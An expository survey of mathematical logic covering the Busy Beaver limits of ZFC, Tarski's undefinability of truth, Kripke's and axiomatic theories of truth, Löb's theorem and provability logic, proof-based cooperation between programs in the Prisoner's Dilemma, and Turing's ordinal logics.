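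Later machines search for a contradiction directly. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists one with 748 states from 2016 and one with 432 from August 2025. Four new records followed in October 2026, some found with the help of ChatGPT. Vladimir Reshetnikov announced the smallest, with 215 states, on 21 October, and the wiki links to a computer-checked proof. These machines search for a contradiction in set theory without the axiom of choice, but adding the axiom would not let set theory prove that any more machines run forever.

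If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove the true value of S(215). Suppose it proved that S(215) = k, where k is the true value. It could also prove, by reproducing the calculation, that the 215-state machine is still running after k steps. ZFC could then prove that the machine never halts, and so prove its own consistency.

The proof that S(5) = 47,176,870 uses no methods beyond ZFC, so the smallest n for which ZFC cannot determine S(n) is between 6 and 215. In a 2020 survey, Aaronson conjectured that it is at most 20. More recently, in the comments on his post *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, he guessed that it might be as low as 7, 8 or 9.

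## Can a theory define its own truth?

Gödel had found that no arithmetical formula holds of exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, but the result is now named after the Polish logician Alfred Tarski. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Semantic Theory of Truth*, Tarski began a monograph on truth in 1931 and published it in Polish in 1933.

### Tarski's theorem

Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth*, explained his starting point with an example: "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. The quotation marks on the left make a name for the sentence, while the right side is about snow. Tarski counted a definition of truth for a language as adequate if it implies such an equivalence for every sentence of the language. For a formula Tr(x) that is supposed to define truth in arithmetic, this means

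Tr(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ

for every arithmetical sentence φ. No formula of arithmetic satisfies all these *Tarski equivalences*. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence L for which PA proves

L ↔ ¬Tr(⌜L⌝).

PA proves L ↔ ¬Tr(⌜L⌝), where L is a formal version of the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true". The Tarski equivalence for L is Tr(⌜L⌝) ↔ L, and the two together imply L ↔ ¬L, a contradiction. So a consistent theory that contains PA cannot prove all the Tarski equivalences for a formula Tr of its own language. The equivalences cannot all be true either, because everything PA proves is true, including L ↔ ¬Tr(⌜L⌝), and so the equivalence for L is false.

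Provability does not lead to the same contradiction. With ¬□ in place of ¬Tr, the diagonal lemma gives the Gödel sentence G, for which PA proves G ↔ ¬□G. A contradiction would also require □G ↔ G, which PA does not prove. We can define provability because a proof is a finite object, so "some number codes a proof of φ" works for every φ, however complicated. Truth in general has no such finite certificate, since "for every x, A(x)" is true only if infinitely many instances are true, and each instance may begin with another quantifier. Each of PA's partial truth definitions must be about as complex as the sentences it covers, so no single formula can define truth for all sentences.

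Tarski's theorem goes further than incompleteness. It implies that even a program that could look up the answer to every halting question could not list the truths of arithmetic, because some arithmetical formula defines any set that such a program could list, and no arithmetical formula defines the set of truths.

### Tarski's hierarchy of languages

Deriving the contradiction requires ordinary logic and a language that can both name its own sentences and apply "true" to them. Tarski was unwilling to give up ordinary logic, so he rejected languages that contain their own truth predicate. He instead defined truth for an *object language* in a richer *metalanguage*.

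Let L₀ be the language of arithmetic. An equation is true if both sides have the same value. "Not A" is true if A is not, "A and B" is true if both parts are, and "for every x, A(x)" is true if A(n) is true for every number n. These clauses explain the truth of a sentence in terms of the truth of simpler ones. To define "true" without using the word itself, we can call a sentence true if it belongs to a set of sentences that satisfies all the clauses. This definition uses variables for sets, but L₀ has variables only for numbers. Tarski required in general that the metalanguage be "essentially richer" than the object language, and adding variables for sets is enough to meet that condition here.

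The metalanguage L₁ contains sentences about truth in L₀, so defining truth for L₁ requires another language, L₂, and so on. Each language has a truth predicate for the one before it but none for itself.

Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, objected that English has one word "true", not an infinite series of them. A defender of the hierarchy can reply that a speaker attaches an unspoken level to the word each time, but a speaker often cannot know which level to choose. Suppose John Dean, President Nixon's former lawyer, claims that everything Nixon says about the Watergate scandal is false, and Nixon claims the same about Dean. Each means to include the other's claim, so each would need a higher level than the other, which is impossible. Yet the facts may settle whether both claims are true. If Dean has made one other claim about Watergate that is true, then Nixon's claim is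 false. If everything else Nixon has said about Watergate is also false, then Dean's claim is true.

Kripke used such examples to argue that whether a statement about truth leads to paradox can depend on what other people happen to have said, so no rule of grammar can identify the paradoxical sentences in advance. He also complained that nobody had properly defined Tarski's hierarchy beyond the finite levels, although one needs a transfinite level even to state that "snow is white" is true, that it is true that it is true, and so on without end.

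### Kripke's construction

Kripke used a single predicate Tr that may be undefined for some sentences. He evaluated compound sentences by rules from the logician Stephen Kleene. "Not A" is true if A is false, and false if A is true. "A or B" is true if at least one part is true, even if the other has no value, and false if both are false. "For every x, A(x)" is true if all instances are true, and false if at least one is false. In all other cases, the sentence has no value.

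1. At stage 0, Tr is undefined for every sentence. We evaluate all the sentences we can.
2. At stage 1, Tr is true of the sentences that came out true, false of those that came out false, and undefined for the rest. We evaluate again, and continue in this way.
3. After all the finite stages comes stage ω, where Tr combines the verdicts of every earlier stage. Then come stages ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on.

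The liar λ is the sentence ¬Tr(⌜λ⌝), and the *truth-teller* τ is the sentence Tr(⌜τ⌝), or "this sentence is true".

| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 4 | true | true | true | true |
| "2 + 2 = 4" is true | – | true | true | true |
| "'2 + 2 = 4' is true" is true | – | – | true | true |
| "2 + 2 = 5" is true | – | false | false | false |
| However often we put "it is true that" before "2 + 2 = 4", the result is true | – | – | – | true |
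| Liar λ | – | – | – | – |
| Truth-teller τ | – | – | – | – |

Once a sentence has a value, it keeps it, because the rules assign values only on the basis of definite values, and making Tr defined in more cases doesn't change those. The language has only countably many sentences, so eventually a stage adds nothing new. At this stage, called a *fixed point*, Tr is true of exactly the sentences that are true in the language containing Tr. For arithmetic, Kripke found that the process stops at the first nonrecursive ordinal, the least ordinal that is not the length of any ordering of the natural numbers that a program can compute.

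The liar λ and the truth-teller τ never get a value. If λ first got a value at some stage, Tr would already be defined for λ at that stage, so λ would have had a value earlier. The same argument applies to τ. The fixed point reached in this way is the least one, because every sentence that has a value there has the same value at every other fixed point. Kripke called a sentence *grounded* if it has a value at this least fixed point.

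If we start with Tr true of τ and undefined elsewhere, τ is true at every stage and the process reaches a different fixed point. Another starting point makes τ false. The liar has no value in any fixed point. If λ were true there, Tr would be true of λ, so λ, which is ¬Tr(⌜λ⌝), would be false. If λ were false, the same reasoning would make it true. Kripke defined a *paradoxical* sentence as one that has no value in any fixed point. The truth-teller is ungrounded but not paradoxical. If the facts settle Dean's and Nixon's claims, those claims are grounded at a level that depends on the facts.

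### What the fixed point leaves out

The liar sentence λ has no truth value at the fixed point, so neither does "λ or not λ", which is an instance of the law of excluded middle. Kripke nevertheless denied that he was changing logic, because he did not count "undefined" as a third truth value, and a logical law whose parts all have truth values still comes out true.

*Supervaluations*, an alternative that Kripke borrowed from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, restore the law of excluded middle. A sentence counts as true if it would be true under every way of filling in the undefined cases of Tr. "λ or not λ" is then true although neither part is, so we can no longer work out the truth of a sentence from the truth of its parts.

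Another loss is that the language cannot express that the liar is not true at the fixed point. The sentence that would state this, ¬Tr(⌜λ⌝), is the liar itself, which has no value. We can "close off" the predicate by making Tr false of every sentence it was not true of. This makes ¬Tr(⌜λ⌝) true, but Tr is then the truth predicate of the original language. We need a further language to describe truth in the closed-off one, and Kripke conceded that the "ghost of the Tarski hierarchy" remains.

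Some languages can express more of their own semantics than others. *On Languages That Contain Their Own Ungroundedness Predicate* (Wintein, 2011) specifies circumstances in which a language can contain its own truth and falsity predicates and also a predicate that holds of exactly its ungrounded sentences. Researchers at MIRI later weakened the Tarski equivalences instead, using a predicate that assigns probabilities to sentences.

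### When truth adds arithmetical strength

One can also add Tr to PA as a new symbol and state axioms for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005, revised November 2025) surveys the resulting theories.

The simplest one adds the Tarski equivalences for all sentences that do not contain Tr. It proves no new arithmetic. A proof uses only finitely many of these equivalences, say those for φ₁, …, φₙ, and we can replace Tr(x) throughout by the arithmetical formula

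(x = ⌜φ₁⌝ and φ₁) or … or (x = ⌜φₙ⌝ and φₙ).

PA proves the equivalences for this formula, so it proves the same arithmetical conclusion. The replacement also shows why Tarski found the equivalences too weak. They do not imply that, for every sentence, either it or its negation is true, because the replacement formula holds of neither when both are missing from the list.

A stronger theory, CT, has Tarski's clauses as single axioms that cover all arithmetical sentences, and extends PA's induction to formulas containing Tr. Because CT has a single truth predicate for all these sentences, it can prove by induction on the length of a proof that everything PA proves is true, and so it proves Con(PA). Partial truth definitions allow this argument only for finite parts of PA.

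CT is as strong as ACA, which extends the induction of ACA₀ to formulas that quantify over sets. In CT, a formula with one variable can stand in for a set of numbers, and "the formula is true of n" can stand in for "n belongs to the set".

The extra strength comes from combining truth with induction. If induction covers only formulas without Tr, the theory, known as CT⁻, proves no more arithmetic than PA. Henryk Kotlarski, Stanislav Krajewski and Alistair Lachlan proved this in 1981 using infinite structures, and finitary proofs followed only in 2015. Even an axiom stating that all of PA's induction axioms are true adds no arithmetic to CT⁻, because the theory still cannot use induction to pass from the truth of the axioms to the truth of all the theorems.

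Without that induction, in some structures with infinite "numbers", Tr can hold of a disjunction "0 ≠ 0 or 0 ≠ 0 or …" with infinitely many parts. The axiom that every true disjunction, whatever its length, has a true part rules this out. But Cezary Cieśliński, Mateusz Łełyk and Bartosz Wcisło showed in 2024 that this axiom also makes CT⁻ strong enough to prove Con(PA). Adding the converse, that a disjunction with a true part is true, does not let CT⁻ prove any new theorems of arithmetic.

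These results matter to *deflationists*, philosophers who hold that truth is only a device for making general statements and explains nothing. Leon Horsten, Stewart Shapiro and Jeffrey Ketland argued that a deflationist theory of truth should therefore prove nothing new about other subjects, but CT does. Hartry Field replied that CT's new theorems depend on induction, a principle about numbers. This reply is reasonable for CT but weaker for the axiom about disjunctions, which looks like a plain statement about truth.

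### Kripke–Feferman and Friedman–Sheard

In CT, Tr applies only to sentences without Tr. Vann McGee showed in 1992 that if a truth predicate applies to its own language, it is not enough to exclude only the Tarski equivalences that cause contradictions. For any arithmetical sentence φ, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence D equivalent to "Tr(⌜D⌝) ↔ φ". If we add the Tarski equivalence for D, we can replace Tr(⌜D⌝) with D, so D is equivalent to "D ↔ φ", which holds only if φ is true. Adding the right Tarski equivalence therefore lets us prove any arithmetical sentence, including false ones that PA does not refute, such as ¬Con(PA).

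Instead one can choose general principles, and two attractive ones conflict:

- A sentence's negation is true if and only if the sentence is not true.
- "A is true" is true if and only if A is true.

The principles for negation and repeated truth lead to a contradiction when applied to the liar sentence λ, which is "λ is not true". By the principle for negation, λ is true if and only if "λ is true" is not true. By the principle for repeated truth, this holds if and only if λ is not true. So λ is true if and only if it is not true.

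The Kripke–Feferman theory, KF, keeps the principle for repeated truth. Its axioms turn Kripke's rules into general statements, with separate clauses for negated sentences. For example, "not (A and B)" is true if and only if "not A" or "not B" is true. Feferman showed in 1991 that KF is as strong as Tarski's hierarchy extended through all levels below ε₀. KF can define the truth predicate of each level by restricting Tr to the sentences that predicate applies to. To reach level α, KF needs induction up to α, which Gentzen's jump provides for every α below ε₀.

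*Minimising Disquotational Truth* (2026) recalls Feferman's result that a set of sentences is a fixed point in the construction if and only if the KF axioms hold when Tr is interpreted as that set over the natural numbers.

KF proves that the liar sentence λ is true if and only if "not λ" is true, so either both are true or neither is. Kripke's construction excludes the first case, and some authors add an axiom to KF that does the same. With this axiom, KF proves that λ is not true. But that statement is λ itself, so KF proves a sentence and also proves that the sentence is not true. This happens because KF applies classical logic to a truth predicate that does not obey it. In 2006 Volker Halbach and Leon Horsten formulated PKF, a version that uses Kleene's rules instead. PKF avoids the mismatch but proves much less arithmetic, even though it changes the logic only for sentences that contain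 Tr.

Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard's theory FS, published in 1987, keeps the principle for negation. It extends all of CT's clauses to sentences containing Tr. For repeated truth it has two rules, which allow one to infer Tr(⌜φ⌝) from a theorem φ and φ from a theorem Tr(⌜φ⌝). Halbach showed in 1994 that FS is as strong as all the finite levels of Tarski's hierarchy together, which makes it far weaker than KF.

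A process of revision explains these rules. It starts with any set of sentences as the interpretation of Tr, evaluates every sentence classically, takes the set of true sentences as the new interpretation, and repeats. The liar sentence changes its truth value at each step, but arithmetical sentences keep the same value from the first step on. If a proof in FS uses the rules n times, its conclusion holds after more than n revisions, whatever the starting set. The arithmetical theorems of FS are therefore true.

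### McGee's theorem

McGee's *How truthlike can a predicate be?* (1985) proves a result implying that FS is ω-inconsistent, meaning that FS proves that some number has a certain property, but also proves of each particular number that it lacks the property. The version of the argument below is from Stern's *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result* (2017).

A sentence φ is *ω-true* if φ is true, "φ is true" is true, "'φ is true' is true" is true, and so on for every finite number of repetitions. A single formula can express this, because adding another "is true" is a calculation on codes. If φ is ω-true, then "φ is ω-true" is also true, because it is a general statement whose instances are all true, and FS has the axiom that any such statement is true.

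1. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence γ that is equivalent to "γ is not ω-true".
2. Suppose γ is ω-true. Then γ is true, and so "γ is not ω-true" is true.
3. But "γ is ω-true" is true as well, and in FS no sentence is true together with its negation. So γ is not ω-true.
4. By step 1, FS has now proved γ. Its rule then yields Tr(⌜γ⌝), Tr(⌜Tr(⌜γ⌝)⌝) and so on, one at a time.

FS thus proves each sentence in this series and also proves that not all of them are true. It is still consistent, but its theorems cannot all hold if the only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on. This is a serious defect in a theory of truth for arithmetic, even though its arithmetical theorems are correct, because its general statements about truth also apply to things that are not actual sentences.

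Stern traces the problem to Gödel's second theorem. If we allow the inference from all the numerical instances to the general statement, ω-truth satisfies the three derivability conditions. But FS also proves that no contradiction is ω-true, which cannot be proved of a predicate that satisfies those conditions.

Giving up classical logic does not automatically help. Fjellstad's *ω-Inconsistency without Cuts and Nonstandard Models* shows that a theory of truth can be ω-inconsistent even in a logic where one cannot always chain inferences together.

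### Capturing the least fixed point

KF holds at every fixed point, so its axioms do not pick out the least one, which Kripke thought was the most natural model of truth. In *Axiomatizing semantic theories of truth*, Fischer and colleagues (2014) discuss when a list of axioms captures a construction like his. They consider whether the two have a similar structure, whether they have the same proof-theoretic strength, and whether the axioms fix the intended interpretation.

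In 2014 John Burgess added to KF a minimality schema, by which any formula that obeys the same clauses as Tr holds of every true sentence. The new theory, μKF, is much stronger than KF because it contains ID₁, which extends PA with least fixed points of arithmetical definitions. ID₁ is impredicative, since it describes a set by comparing it with all sets that obey certain clauses, including the set itself. Yet even over the ordinary natural numbers, the least fixed point is not the only interpretation of Tr that satisfies the axioms of μKF. No formal theory can prove exactly the sentences that are true at the least fixed point, because a program can list a theory's theorems but not those truths.

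Andrea Cantini's theory VF (1990) is an axiomatic counterpart of the supervaluation approach. It proves that "λ or not λ" is true and has the same arithmetical strength as ID₁. *Supervaluations, truth, and intuitionistic logic* (2025) cites a conjecture of Halbach's that theories in which the truth of a sentence depends on its parts correspond in strength to predicative mathematics. KF and VF fit this pattern, but μKF does not fit easily, because it keeps KF's clauses and gets its extra strength from minimality. The paper adapts supervaluations to intuitionistic logic, where they may suit a constructive mathematician better.

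The exact strength of some newer theories of this kind is still unknown. *Supervaluation-Style Truth Revisited* (2025) proves that one of them, IT⁻, is at least as strong as Tarski's hierarchy through all levels below ε₀, which has the same strength as KF. The paper leaves open whether IT⁻ is stronger.

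## Can a theory trust its own proofs?

In Kripke's construction the sentence "this sentence is true" never gets a truth value. In 1952 the American logician Leon Henkin asked about its counterpart for provability. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence H for which T proves

H ↔ □H.

H is therefore true exactly when T proves it. Gödel's sentence G is true exactly when T does *not* prove it, and T cannot prove G if T is consistent. For H, there is no obvious contradiction in assuming either that T proves it or that T does not.

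Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T proves H. His argument gives a more general result, *Löb's theorem*:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

Henkin's sentence is a special case, because T proves □H → H. The theorem is surprising because □φ → φ looks harmless. Anyone who trusts PA will agree that if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true, whether or not there is such a proof. But by Löb's theorem, PA proves this conditional only if it proves the conjecture.

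### Löb's proof and Curry's paradox

Löb's proof resembles the logician Haskell Curry's paradox, which seems to prove anything, such as that Santa Claus exists. The paradox starts from the sentence S, "If S is true, then Santa Claus exists".

1. Suppose that S is true.
2. Then what S states is the case: if S is true, Santa Claus exists.
3. We are supposing that S is true, so Santa Claus exists.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if S is true, then Santa Claus exists.
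5. That is just what S states, so S is true.
6. By steps 4 and 5, Santa Claus exists.

Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable". Assume that T proves □φ → φ, and let L be a sentence such that T proves L ↔ (□L → φ). D1, D2 and D3 are the derivability conditions from Gödel's second theorem.

| Line | T proves | Reason | Santa Claus step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → φ) | diagonal lemma | |
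| 2 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | D1 | |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → φ) | D2 | 2 |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | D2 | 2 |
| 5 | □L → □□L | D3 | 3 |
| 6 | □L → □φ | lines 4 and 5 | 3 |
| 7 | □L → φ | line 6 and the assumption | 4 |
| 8 | L | line 7 and the diagonal lemma | 5 |
| 9 | □L | D1 | 5 |
| 10 | φ | lines 7 and 9 | 6 |

The Santa Claus argument moves freely from "S is true" to what S states, which requires the Tarski equivalence for S. The derivability conditions do not allow the corresponding move for provability, from □φ to φ. Löb's proof makes this move only once, at line 7, where the theorem's assumption permits it. Without that assumption, the proof stops at line 6, which establishes only that if L is provable, so is φ.

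Gödel's second theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is ⊥, the sentence 0 = 1. Since ⊥ is refutable, □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which is Con(T). So if T proves Con(T), it proves 0 = 1.

Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and let T′ be T with ¬φ as a new axiom. Then T′ proves ¬□φ, the statement that T does not prove φ. T′ also proves that if T does not prove φ, adding ¬φ to T causes no contradiction. T′ therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, which means T proves φ.

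### The reflection schema

The *reflection schema* for T consists of the axioms □φ → φ, one for each sentence φ. If T is sound, all of them are true. But T proves □φ → φ only when it proves φ, in which case the implication follows trivially. A consistent T therefore cannot prove the whole schema.

T has no such difficulty with particular proofs. For every number n and every sentence φ, T proves

Prf(n, ⌜φ⌝) → φ.

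For any given number n, T proves that if n codes a proof of φ, then φ, because T either proves φ or refutes Prf(n, ⌜φ⌝) by calculation. But □φ means only that *some* number codes a proof of φ, and T cannot combine all these cases into one argument.

T is like a person who stands by each of her beliefs but will not say that they are reliable. We would probably call her modest, since she remembers having been wrong. A sound T has no past errors and simply doesn't settle whether its proofs are reliable. A person can also come to trust her judgement because of a good track record, whereas a proof in T can use only T's axioms.

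Comparing proof to belief gives an intuitive picture of Löb's theorem. Suppose a patient is convinced that if she believes her treatment will work, it will. If her beliefs obey the derivability conditions, Löb's argument leads her to believe that it will work. Real people's beliefs do not obey these conditions, since nobody believes every consequence of what they believe.

One can extend T by adding its reflection schema as new axioms, but the larger theory, if consistent, cannot prove its own reflection schema.

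### Provability logic

*Provability logic*, or GL (for Gödel and Löb), studies □ without regard to how formulas are coded. Its axioms are the laws of propositional logic, D2, and Löb's theorem in the form □(□p → p) → □p. It also has a rule for inferring □p from a theorem p. In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence that results from replacing the formula's letters with arithmetical sentences. GL is therefore complete, in the sense that it contains every general law of this kind that PA can prove about its own provability. Unlike PA, GL is decidable. In GL, every self-referential equation for p in which p occurs only inside boxes has exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence. The solution of p ↔ ¬□p is ¬□⊥, which is why G is equivalent to Con(T). The solution of p ↔ □p is a trivial truth such as 0 = 0. The solution of p ↔ (□p → q) is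 □q → q, so the sentence L in Löb's proof is equivalent to the theorem's assumption.

### Two programs that cooperate

Löb's theorem also has a constructive use in the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a player one point more whatever the other does, so two players who choose independently and care only about their own points will both defect.

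Now suppose the players are programs that can read each other's source code before they choose. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself can cooperate safely, but changing a single comment in one copy makes both defect. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied a more flexible program called *FairBot*. FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, no opponent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

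Vladimir Slepnev first proved that two FairBots cooperate with each other, although one might expect both to defect because each seems to be waiting for the other. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first".

1. PA proves □A → B and □B → A, because this is how the programs work.
2. PA proves □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both sentences yields a proof of each.
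3. PA therefore proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A and B.

Each program therefore finds a proof that the other will cooperate. The argument does not depend on how the programs are written, so two FairBots in different programming languages also cooperate.

The programs cooperate with each other, rather than defect, because they act on proofs of *cooperation*. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe a program called CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). Two CUPODs defect against each other, although CUPOD looks friendlier because it cooperates by default. The proof is the argument above with cooperation and defection swapped.

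FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would gain by defecting. PrudentBot, another program from the 2014 paper, avoids this. It cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it and a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. It looks for the second proof in PA + Con(PA), because PA alone is not enough. FairBot defects against DefectBot only because PA does not prove the false sentence "DefectBot cooperates", and a theory that proves this about PA also proves that PA is consistent.

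### Proofs of limited length

FairBot would search forever if there were no proof to find. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, therefore considered FairBotₖ, which looks only at proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds none. Two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate whenever k is large enough. Critch reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, and all of them either gave the wrong answer or justified the right one with an invalid argument.

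The ordinary form of Löb's theorem does not show this. Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof of at most k characters. For any particular k, PA proves □ₖφ → φ for every sentence φ, even a false one, because it can go through the finitely many texts of that length. If Löb's theorem held for a single k, PA would prove everything. Critch's version instead has a variable k and a function f that sets the length limit:

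If T proves "for every k, □_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k)", and f grows fast enough, then T proves p(k) for all k above some threshold.

For two FairBots, p(k) is the statement that FairBotₖ cooperates with its copy, and f(k) = k. The limit is not a problem because Löb's argument with k as a variable is a single proof of fixed length. Applying it to a particular number k adds only about as many characters as it takes to write k a few times. For k = 10¹⁰⁰, this is a tiny fraction of the 10¹⁰⁰ characters allowed.

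The 2016 preprint requires only that f grow fast enough, but T must also be able to prove that it does. Let f(k) be k unless some text of at most k characters is a proof of 0 = 1 in T, in which case f(k) is 0. If T is consistent, f(k) is always k. Yet T easily proves that 0 = 1 has no proof of at most f(k) characters, because any such proof would make f(k) zero. T therefore proves □_{f(k)}⊥ → ⊥ for every k, so the theorem as the preprint states it would make T inconsistent. The trick is much like Rosser's. The theorem still holds for functions such as f(k) = k, whose growth T can prove. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, seems to have this condition in mind when he calls for establishing the "internal domination" that Critch's theorem requires and then using a "repaired cooperation argument".

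Löb's proof also uses D3, so we now need to know how long a proof must be to show that another proof exists. Critch expected this length to grow linearly with the length of the original proof, and his later work with Dennis and Russell assumed that it did. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) removed the assumption by proving, for a specific proof system based on PA, that the length is at most a degree-16 polynomial in the length of the original proof. This bound is enough because Löb's argument applies it only to proofs whose length is a power of the number of digits in k, and the sixteenth power of such a length is still far below k when k is large.

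A Lean formalization, built on the library of Saitou and Noguchi, checks the whole theory. It has about 159,000 lines, 96,000 of them for the polynomial bound. Language models wrote most of the code, but a reader only has to trust Lean, the library and ten definitions.

The work also corrected a claim by Critch and his co-authors about a program that defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They had stated that it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates, but it defects against every opponent once its limit on proof length is large enough. If there were a proof that the program defects, there would also be a proof of "if it cooperates, its opponent defects", since the "if" part would be false. The program would find this second proof and defect. So if it is provable that the program defects, then it does defect, and the bounded form of Löb's theorem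 implies that this is provable.

When FairBotₖ plays CUPOD with the same limit in this proof system, FairBotₖ defects and CUPOD cooperates. Exchanging the two actions turns each program into the other, and the proof system treats the actions symmetrically, so the two programs must choose opposite actions. FairBotₖ never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

### How long must the proofs be?

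Nobody has calculated how large k must be for two FairBots to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues show that a threshold exists, but their argument uses Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees a proof without giving its length. Levine asks more generally how many symbols the shortest proof of φ may need, given a proof of □φ → φ with k symbols. He suggests starting with a weak proof system and two specific programs, and using a computer to find the smallest limit at which they cooperate. Even a modest threshold might be impractical, because FairBotₖ in its simplest form tries every possible text up to the limit.

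A harder problem arises when a program's choice depends on another program's search failing. The obvious way to prove that a sentence has no proof of up to k symbols is to check every text up to that length, but writing out those checks takes far more than k symbols. For each n, the proof system can prove that it contains no proof of a contradiction with n or fewer symbols. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that this takes at least n^ε symbols for some ε > 0, but according to Duclaux and colleagues it is unknown whether about n symbols are enough. Of the 78 pairings among the twelve programs in their main table, 9 depend on questions at least as hard as this one. In one of them, FairBotₖ plays a program that cooperates with everyone except CUPOD. That program cooperates with FairBotₖ because its search for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD fails. FairBotₖ cooperates in return only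 if it can prove this failure within k symbols.

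## What happens when trust is added one level at a time?

Anyone who trusts a theory T can add its reflection schema as new axioms, which gives the theory T+1. T+1 proves that T is consistent, because one of the new axioms is □⊥ → ⊥, but it does not prove its own reflection schema. T+2 therefore adds the schema for T+1, T+3 adds the schema for T+2, and so on. If T is sound, every theory in the series is sound, because each step adds only true axioms.

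The series continues past the finite numbers. T+ω has all the axioms of T, T+1, T+2 and so on. A proof in T+ω uses only finitely many of them, so it is also a proof in some T+n. T+ω does not prove its own reflection schema, and adding that schema gives stage ω + 1. In general, stage α + 1 adds the schema for stage α, and a stage without an immediate predecessor has all the axioms of the stages before it. Turing described such a series in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939) and asked whether every mathematical problem has a solution at some stage.

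### What one step adds

The reflection schema has two forms. Logicians call the form we have used so far, with one axiom for each sentence, *local*. The *uniform* schema also covers formulas with a variable:

for every x, if T proves φ(x), then φ(x).

Here "T proves φ(x)" means that T proves the sentence we get by putting the numeral for x into φ. The uniform schema can turn infinitely many separate theorems into one general theorem. From now on, T+1 contains the uniform schema.

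Goodstein's theorem shows the difference. PA proves of each Goodstein sequence that it ends, but not of all of them at once. PA+1 does:

1. Gentzen's jump gives a recipe that turns any n into a PA-proof of induction up to a tower of ω's high enough for the sequence from n. PA then proves that this sequence ends.
2. PA can verify that the recipe works for every n. It therefore proves "for every n, PA proves that the sequence from n ends".
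3. The uniform schema lets PA+1 conclude that for every n, the sequence from n ends.

A recipe that follows each Goodstein sequence to its end and writes down the calculation also produces a PA-proof for each n. This is not enough, because PA could verify that the recipe always succeeds only if PA already proved Goodstein's theorem.

Published results agree with this argument. *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024) records that, provably in PA, all primitive recursive Goodstein sequences end if and only if PA is Σ₁-sound. The uniform schema for PA implies Σ₁-soundness, so it also implies that these sequences end. *A mathematical commitment without computational strength* (Freund, 2020) cites Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy's result that adding the uniform schema to PA is equivalent to adding induction up to ε₀ for all formulas.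 One step of reflection therefore adds exactly the kind of induction that Gentzen showed PA lacks.

The local schema is too weak to prove Goodstein's theorem, however often one repeats it. A Π₁ statement has the form "for every x, A(x)", where a calculation can check A(x) for each x. If T proves φ, it also proves □φ → φ. If T does not prove φ, then "T does not prove φ" is a true Π₁ statement, and it implies □φ → φ. So T together with all true Π₁ statements proves the local schema for T and, by the same reasoning, the schema for every later stage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory* gives this argument.

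True Π₁ statements, however, do not help to prove that programs halt. Suppose PA could prove Goodstein's theorem with the help of a true Π₁ statement P. Then PA alone would prove that the following program always halts: given n, it follows the Goodstein sequence from n while searching for a counterexample to P, and it stops when the sequence ends or it finds a counterexample. Since P has no counterexample, the program stops only when the sequence ends. But Goodstein sequences take longer to end than any program that PA can prove halts on every input, so no such P exists.

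### Turing's theorem

Turing proved that for every true Π₁ statement, some version of stage ω + 1 proves it. There can be different versions because to write down a statement about the axioms of stage ω, one needs a description of them. This description is a program that lists the earlier theories, and different programs can list the same theories.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Turing's series used the local schema for Π₂ statements, but consistency statements are enough. Let T₀ be T, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ with Con(Tₙ) as a new axiom. Take Goldbach's conjecture as the Π₁ statement, and consider a program e that, for each n, checks whether every even number from 4 up to n is the sum of two primes. If so, e outputs Tₙ. Otherwise it outputs S + Con(S), where S is the union of all the theories that e ever outputs. Kleene's recursion theorem allows e to refer to its own output.

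1. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is false. From some n on, e outputs S + Con(S), so S contains Con(S) and proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, S is inconsistent.
2. So if S is consistent, the conjecture is true, and PA can prove this implication.
3. S + Con(S) therefore proves the conjecture.

If the conjecture is true, e outputs only T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, so S is the ordinary stage ω, and S + Con(S) is a version of stage ω + 1.

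This does not help anyone prove Goldbach's conjecture. Knowing that S + Con(S) is a version of stage ω + 1 requires knowing that e never finds a counterexample, which is the conjecture itself. If there is a counterexample, S + Con(S) is inconsistent and proves everything.

Turing's proof doesn't need the infinite series of consistency statements. Let T* have the axioms of T, and also 0 = 1 if Goldbach's conjecture has a counterexample. If the conjecture is true, T* has exactly the axioms of T, but Con(T*) still implies the conjecture. Turing needed stage ω + 1 only because stage ω is the first whose description can include such a condition.

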